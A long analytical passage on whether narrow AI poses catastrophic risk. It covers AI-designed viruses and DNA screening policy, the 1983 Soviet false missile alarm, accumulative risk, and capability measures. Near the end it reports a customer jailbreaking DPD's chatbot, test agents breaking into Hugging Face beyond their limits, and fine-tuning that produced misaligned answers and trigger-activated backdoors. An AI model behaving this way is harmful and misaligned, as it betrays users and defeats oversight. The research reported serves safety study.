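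Recent work has also gone beyond listing candidates. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* describes a study in which researchers used AI to design complete genetic instructions for viruses that infect bacteria. They built the designs in a laboratory, and some worked. These viruses don't infect people and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The result weakens the reply that such models produce only theory, at least for simple viruses in the hands of experts.

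One of the models in that study, Evo 2, was trained on trillions of units of DNA, much as a language model is trained on text. It is broader than a chess program, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might well call it general-purpose, as it does AlphaFold 3, but it works only within biology. It cannot run commands on a computer or send an email, and the concern about it doesn't depend on those abilities.

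### Withheld data and screened orders

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and found that the model then did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. But somebody else may be able to undo this precaution by training an open model further on the missing material. A company that runs its model on its own computers keeps more control, but this makes the model harder for outside scientists to inspect and adapt.

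*From Turing to Tomorrow* sets out three options for governments. They can find the riskiest tools and require safeguards, such as giving full access only to researchers with relevant expertise. They can start more gently, by reviewing the published evidence on risk and writing voluntary guidelines with industry. Or they can assume that capable tools will spread, and prepare society to cope with them. Only the last option still works if a dangerous tool is already public.

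Other safeguards apply after the design stage. A genetic sequence on a computer cannot infect anybody until someone turns it into physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step as the key point for intercepting misuse. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with sequences of concern and checks who the customer is. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked adequately. Larger companies began screening voluntarily in the following years.

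On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its earlier DNA screening rules with stricter ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation that also works on biology, explains them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. Suppliers must use screening software that the government's standards institute has verified, and report suspicious orders. Small machines that print DNA in laboratories must not run any job that this software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years. Other governments have done less so far, as the table shows. Its entries for Britain, the European Union and New Zealand come from Mehta and Hopkins.

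| Place | Who must screen, or buy from a supplier that does | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| Britain | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA there | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private suppliers | Bill stalled over genetic modification |

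The American policy does not cover laboratories, companies and individuals that pay for DNA with private money. Bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, ask Congress to make screening compulsory. These executives are asking for regulation of another industry, which is easier than asking for it in their own, but the DNA suppliers have broadly supported it too.

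Screening abroad is patchy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could affect roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. They also warn that AI tools may help people design sequences that no list contains, so screening software will have to assess what a sequence might do. Google DeepMind has developed a watermark for AI-generated proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. Suppliers could use it to recognise a design only if the designer had used a tool that adds the mark.

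None of this would have affected the 2022 list. Those candidates were ordinary chemical molecules, so a DNA supplier would never have seen an order for them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best public evidence on the practical obstacles comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers let 77 of them, chosen at random, use leading chatbots as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

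Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them any technique beyond safety, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

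$$\frac{4/77}{5/76}\approx 0.79$$

so the chatbot group did slightly worse. With only nine successes in total, chance could easily explain this. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means that the chatbots might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers designed the trial expecting success rates of 40.4% with chatbots and 18.8% without. Those figures were far too high, as were the guesses of the experts and forecasters they surveyed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

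Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group also got further, with a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. So chatbots may help novices modestly, but much less than the chatbots' scores on written biology tests might suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

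This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that practice is harder than theory. The trial also did not test whether participants could find a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention and join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to do. But the five successes in the internet group are slight evidence against her point, because they show that a few beginners can learn the core techniques in eight weeks without AI if someone provides the laboratory.

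If the others were held back by a lack of manual skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination, better chatbots would help only a little. But SecureBio and Rand later read the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Developers can correct that kind of failure, and the models of mid-2025 are already well out of date. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

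The trial also tested general chatbots, so it bears only indirectly on narrow design tools. A design tool doesn't teach anyone to handle cells, so a beginner with only such a tool would presumably do no better than these participants. But a trained biologist already has the practical skills and might lack only the design. Hong and colleagues recruited no such people, so a sceptic who cites the trial against the danger from narrow tools is applying it to a case it didn't cover.

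### Catastrophic or existential

A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants to harm twice as many must make and deliver roughly twice as much poison. To kill everyone, they would have to deliver it everywhere, which seems infeasible. Even if every molecule on the 2022 list were as deadly as predicted, the exercise would be evidence of a possible catastrophe, not an existential risk.

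An infection can spread without further work by the attacker. If each case leads to $R$ more, one case leads to $R^n$ new cases in the $n$th round. With $R=2$, the thirty-third round alone would have more new cases than there are people in the world. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people become immune, stay at home or live too far away. Even a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. Such a disease would be existential only if the survivors could never recover, and nobody knows how likely that is. A biological attack could therefore be existential in principle, but most imaginable attacks, though terrible, would fall far short of that.

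A sceptic can thus still believe that misuse of narrow AI will never end humanity, but the reasons have to be the limits of poisons and diseases and people's ability to survive them, not the narrowness of the software. Those reasons don't rule out millions of deaths, and saying only that today's AI is a set of tools doesn't address that possibility. Narrow systems might also contribute to a disaster by failing accidentally or by adding to dangers that build up slowly.

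The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk makes little difference to the people who screen DNA orders. They would stop the same order whether the customer hoped to kill a thousand people or everyone. A sceptic who dislikes talk of extinction can support their work without accepting any claims about machines that resist being switched off.

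## The false missile warning of 1983 and risks that accumulate

A limited system can also contribute to a catastrophe nobody intends if it makes a mistake inside an institution with dangerous weapons. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union.

The computer analysed signals from a new group of satellites called Oko. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most about 15 minutes to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the satellites could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting the hot gases from a missile's engines. The military had connected the satellites to its command system only that year. Relations with the United States were very bad, and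 earlier the same month Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

### The duty officer's judgement

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's job was to check any warning and report it to his superiors. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches and changed its message to "missile strike". Petrov had instructions to rely on the computer.

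He doubted the warning because he had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported only five. Radar operators had seen nothing, though this was weak evidence in the first minutes, when real missiles would still have been below the horizon. The warning had also passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he found it suspiciously strong and clear. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later he realised that nothing had happened. He told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50.

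His suspicion of the checks makes sense statistically. Suppose each of 28 checks wrongly passed half of all false signals. If the checks failed independently of one another, the chance of a false signal passing all of them would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{28}\approx\frac{1}{268{,}000{,}000}$$

which would justify the word "highest". But if all the checks used the same satellite's signal, as seems likely, whatever fooled one of them could fool the rest, and the chance could be as high as one half.

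Forden and colleagues' best guess is that sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and the computer reported more launches as different clouds caught the light. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

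### How near it came to war

The BBC article says that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The alert went up the chain of command automatically, and several command centres above Petrov would have assessed it. If they had all believed it, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which would only have made it possible to transmit a launch order. According to Podvig, the leaders would have ordered a launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

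Chatham House also thinks the alarm could have led to the preliminary command, so the disagreement is mostly about how much protection the remaining steps gave. Podvig seems right about the procedure, and the popular title "the man who saved the world" probably claims too much. But the safeguard he describes, waiting for explosions before launching, applies only to retaliation. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that Soviet leaders who expected an attack might strike first. American intelligence took the possibility seriously and could not rule out a pre-emptive Soviet attack on NATO during a crisis, according to a 1989 document described in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018).

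Podvig adds that false alarms were fairly common. This makes any one of them less worrying, but the risks add up. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war, a hundred of them would together have about a 10% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and later alarms should be less dangerous because engineers usually learn something from each one.

### Old software and new

The computer in Petrov's bunker followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning. The AI Incident Database's *Report 352* nevertheless lists the alarm among AI incidents. The alarm is not evidence of how a language model would behave.

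The 1983 false alarm shows that a program can be dangerous without being general, having goals or controlling a weapon. This one could only issue a warning. Ng's comparison with a hammer fits it poorly, because people don't rely on a hammer to find out whether they are about to be attacked.

A modern system trained on years of satellite data might well be better at distinguishing clouds from missiles. It would still have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and it might fail in rare situations missing from its training data. Greater reliability could also make officers less sceptical. Suppose a new system raises a tenth as many false alarms, but officers who have learned to trust it believe half of them instead of one in twenty. They would then believe as many false alarms as before. Petrov thought that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack had they been on duty instead.

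### Human control since 2024

The best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons is a single sentence. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

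The Soviet system of 1983 would have complied with a promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, since the computer only supplied the evidence. Such a promise therefore does not cover the kind of failure Petrov faced, in which the computer gave a false warning.

AI is most likely to enter nuclear command by helping to supply that evidence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, and Agahi writes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. For now, AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, according to the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), though work continues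 on protecting command systems from cyberattacks. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that an American and a Chinese researcher published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a hotline for military incidents involving AI and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, the two governments could use the same words for very different amounts of automation.

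Governments have agreed on much less. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* claims that no nuclear-armed state supported it, but the outlet is partisan and its account of the vote needs confirmation. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. The summary of the declaration's main points in Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* does not mention AI. The same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026),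 Xi called for people to keep AI under control, while Trump opposed global rules for it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements still have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

A single false alarm is a sudden event, but limited systems might also do damage gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which the journal Philosophical Studies published in 2025. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which one extremely capable AI system abruptly causes an existential catastrophe. Her example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Like Omohundro's chess machine, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would also have a reason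 to use everything on Earth as raw material.

*Accumulative* risk involves many AI systems and many smaller harms. Each harm weakens institutions a little and makes the other harms worse, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Her main illustration is set in 2040 and has the awkward name "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms it combines:

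- **Manipulation.** Fabricated videos and propaganda tailored to each person make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier diseases. People can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Governments watch everyone, and people start to censor themselves.
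- **Economic trouble.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
- **Rights infringement.** Discriminatory profiling and constant monitoring become routine.

None of this ends civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, and riots follow. After years of propaganda, people don't believe their governments, so order is hard to restore. Errors in other AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

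Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

### Weapons, institutions and software

A sceptic can object, with some justification, that in both cases the danger comes from weapons and weak institutions, and that the software is incidental. A false alarm about five missiles would hardly matter in a world without nuclear weapons. The Oko satellites may have made war less likely overall, since they were supposed to double the time leaders had to think.

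But when a disaster requires several conditions, removing any one of them prevents it. Nobody is about to abolish nuclear weapons, but engineers could correct the satellite system within a few years. The objection also concerns the remedy more than the risk. If AI-generated propaganda leaves a country unable to cope with a blackout, the best response may be better institutions, but the propaganda has still contributed to the disaster.

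### Whether the collapse would be existential

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned a regional problem into a global emergency. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Most countries recovered within a few years, partly because scientists also shared their knowledge of the virus and its vaccines quickly.

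Her scenario is weakest at the same point. A blackout and a market crash could kill a great many people, but survivors could rebuild power stations and banks. Of the events she describes, the wars seem most likely to do permanent damage, especially if nuclear, but she says little about why nobody could recover from them. Swoboda and colleagues define existential risk as covering only extinction, so her scenario would probably not meet their definition. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic risk, which is much easier to believe.

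### The missing probability

Another objection is that nobody can say how likely such a chain of events is. Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically than decisive ones. She answers the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it leads people to look for interactions and early warning signs. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the collapse more probable, and she has not yet identified which signs would show that it was approaching.

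The hypothesis becomes easier to test if we state it as a simple equation. Let $R_t$ be the largest shock that society could survive in year $t$, $D_t$ the amount by which AI-driven harms reduce it that year, and $G_t$ the amount that repairs restore. Then

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-D_t+G_t$$

and society collapses in the first year when a shock exceeds $R_t$. Suppose it can survive a shock of 100 at first, loses 6 a year and repairs 4. After 25 years $R_t$ has fallen to 50, and a shock of 60, which it would once have survived, destroys it. If repairs also came to 6 a year, nothing would accumulate.

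So the hypothesis depends on damage exceeding repair for a long time. Ng's comparison with aviation is relevant because aviation engineers have fixed faults faster than new ones appeared. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but gives no data showing that society's resilience is falling overall. The individual harms are real and some are serious, but institutions respond to them, as California did with its law on companion chatbots.

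Kasirzadeh offers the 2040 scenario as one illustration among many possible ones. A critic who instead multiplied the probabilities of all its steps and got a tiny number would show only that this particular story is unlikely. She argues that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk. She may be right, but the comparison gives little support to accumulative risk, because people's estimates of the probability of decisive risk differ by a factor of a million.

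### The premise at stake

If Kasirzadeh's argument succeeds, step 2 of the objection is false. That step claims that the arguments for existential risk concern general systems that act on their own, but her argument does not require any single system to be general or to resist control. Step 3 would then not follow, even if step 1 were entirely true.

Her scenario is a less clear test than this suggests, because it includes AI agents and assistants that do many kinds of work. A sceptic could accept that recommendation software, face recognition and automated trading weaken institutions but still doubt that narrow programs alone could eliminate 40% of jobs. The argument would then depend on more general systems, though not superintelligent ones.

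It would also weaken step 5. If disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs can make a permanent collapse more likely, then work to reduce those harms also reduces existential risk, and the two concerns compete less than the distraction hypothesis assumes.

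## What researchers expected in 2022 and how general systems became

The narrowness premise is partly a forecast that AI systems will stay narrow. In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS or ICML, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations.

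Gates asked whether very general AI would ever come, using "AGI" loosely for systems that might be able to do the thinking in every current human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. Of the 97 researchers, 73 (75%) said at some point that such systems would come. Of those 73, 32% expected them within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people gave more than one answer.

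Another 22% thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see it coming from current progress. This is a reasonable form of the narrowness premise, because they were inferring the future from the systems they knew. Not everyone held this view firmly, since nine of the thirty people who said at some point that AGI would never come went on to give a date in the same conversation. Only about a dozen of the researchers worked on language. None of them expected AGI within 50 years, but the most general systems of the next few years came from their field.

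Gates also presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, the analysts counted 55 as accepting the argument. But they counted anyone who ever called it valid as accepting it, and 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people said both. The analysts counted 55 people as accepting a second argument, that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and 36 as not accepting it.

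Sceptics of the first argument commonly replied that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that they would test systems before releasing them, that humans have conflicting aims too, and that perfect obedience isn't necessary. These replies are about how well people would manage general systems, and none of them depends on AI being narrow. But researchers who thought AGI would never come were less likely to accept the argument, so beliefs about future systems did matter.

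The figures are best read as a rough picture of a divided field, because the interviews have serious limits, which the analysts acknowledge. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one that seemed unlikely to interest the person. One assistant did most of the tagging (sorting answers into categories), which nobody systematically checked and which the analysts call "somewhat haphazard". The interviews may also have changed the opinions they were recording, since 51% of participants said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

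### From one game to any text

When Gates held the interviews, the most famous AI system was probably still AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it used both to search ahead. The first network learned by predicting the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo took in board positions and produced moves, and more training made it better only at Go.

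A large language model also starts by learning to predict, but it predicts text. Developers split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position $t$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over $T$ tokens:

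$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next. The loss is small when the model gave the right tokens high probabilities. *Perplexity*, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, expresses the loss in a form that is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

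Ordinary text is full of arithmetic, translation and programming, although the formula has no term for any of them. A model that can add will better predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and one that can translate French will better predict the English half of a bilingual page. Text also includes chess games, recipes and legal judgments, and learning to predict these lowers the same loss, so nobody has to choose the abilities in advance. People can then use these abilities by writing something whose likely continuation is the answer.

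OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most current AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, although AI may look like older software, with a separate technique for each capability. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because good predictions make it possible to store a text in less space. A token that the predictor gives a probability of one half needs one bit, while a token given a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten.

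Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls it a good candidate for one such measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and companies measure it on different data. It also doesn't improve when a model works through a problem in steps before answering, although this makes models far more capable.

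Prediction explains the breadth of current systems, but not everything they can do. Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which is one reason a model with very broad knowledge can be much better at some kinds of work than at others.

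### One model on unrelated tests

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model has been given tests that AlphaGo could not have taken. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on small interactive games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. OpenAI also says Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in its own rating of cyberattack ability.

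The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. Astra's score on the games rose to 99.9% when the test used software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context.

A sceptic could reply that Astra is a large bundle of narrow skills. Perhaps it is, and the games are meant to test this by giving a model something unfamiliar. But the reply isn't enough to support the objection to existential risk. Step 1 is reassuring because a narrow system can't act outside its task. A system that can do mathematics, write programs and attack computers could do much the same harm whether it has one general ability or a thousand separate ones.

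### How long a task can be

Test scores are hard to compare over time, because models reach the top of one test and researchers replace it with another. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, therefore measures tasks by how long they take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

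METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One can write the curve as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half.

On this measure, METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is roughly eight doublings in three years. The second figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, too few of which are hard enough to show where the newest models fail.

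The 50% figure can easily overstate a model's abilities. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* compares it with the 80% horizon, which METR reads from the same curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These values imply that $k$ is about 0.6. If the curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

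Equal multiples of time may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones turned out to be hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth on METR's chart was easier to achieve than it looks, and the later growth was harder.

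Another criticism is about METR's choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths most relevant to its argument, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were computer-security contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. A long horizon on such tasks doesn't show that a model could run a hospital ward or settle a family dispute.

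The time horizon is a less useful test of narrowness than its fame suggests, because all the tasks involve software. It measures how much work an agent can do in one broad field, but it does show that agents can carry a piece of work through many steps.

### New results from November 2026

METR updated its work on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

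Models kept improving quickly at tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though a design could presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR.

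Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its coding agents perform on tasks its researchers needed done. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

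These rates are well below what METR's chart might lead someone to expect. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies success on about 70% of three-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour tasks, and OpenAI's October agents presumably used newer and stronger models. The comparison is rough because the companies, tasks and ways of judging success all differ, but the gap is large and in the direction that critics of the chart predicted.

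Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them, whereas real work is messier. He also argues that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence against the fastest forecasts, in which AI does years of human work by itself in 2027.

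It is weaker evidence for the narrowness premise. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis, 43% of building research infrastructure and 25% of writing the software that runs finished models for users. The agents are unreliable, and in some jobs they fail most of the time, but a narrow system would score zero on nearly all of these kinds of task. Naam himself calls the abilities impressive, and he disagrees with people who think they are growing too fast for anyone to keep up.

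### Narrow products on general models

A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parcels no longer has to train one from scratch. It can rent a general-purpose model and write instructions, such as "You help customers find their parcels. Do not discuss anything else." The software adds these instructions to the start of every conversation. The result looks like a narrow product to the customer, and the company may honestly describe it as one.

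But the model can still do everything it could do before. The instructions make some answers more likely than others, and a determined customer can write something that outweighs them. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off part of its customer-service chatbot after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. The consequences were no worse than embarrassment, but a small program trained only to look up parcels could not have written the poem.

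With *fine-tuning*, the company goes further and trains the general model on extra examples of the task, which changes its weights. A few thousand good answers to customers might be enough, because the model can already use the language and only has to learn the company's style and rules. The product usually becomes better at its task, but the training doesn't remove everything else the model learned.

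Developers can keep a product narrow more dependably by restricting what the surrounding software does with the model's output. A spam filter, for example, can return only a label. Many useful products can't work this way. A coding agent must run commands, and limits on its access can fail, as they did in July 2026 when AI agents taking a bounded test broke into the company Hugging Face. An engineer who calls a product narrow may mean its purpose, its instructions or its permissions, but only narrow permissions make it safe in the way the objection requires.

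### A lesson in bad code

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can even change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the future of humanity.

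The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Another language model scored the answers. The team had chosen the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers, so 20% is not the rate an ordinary user would see. Nature later published a version of the work with rates as high as 50% in some cases.

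Two controls make the result more convincing. When the team fine-tuned the model on the same amount of secure code, the misaligned answers did not appear. The model also behaved normally on other tasks when the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on the assistant harming a user who had asked for honest help.

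In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's request included a trigger phrase. After training, the model gave misaligned answers mostly when the phrase was present. A company that tested such a model without knowing the phrase could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

Some simple mathematics shows why a narrow lesson can spread. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $f(q)$ for its tendency to give a harmful answer to an unrelated question $q$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the tendency changes by roughly

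$$\Delta f(q)\approx\nabla_\theta f(q)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

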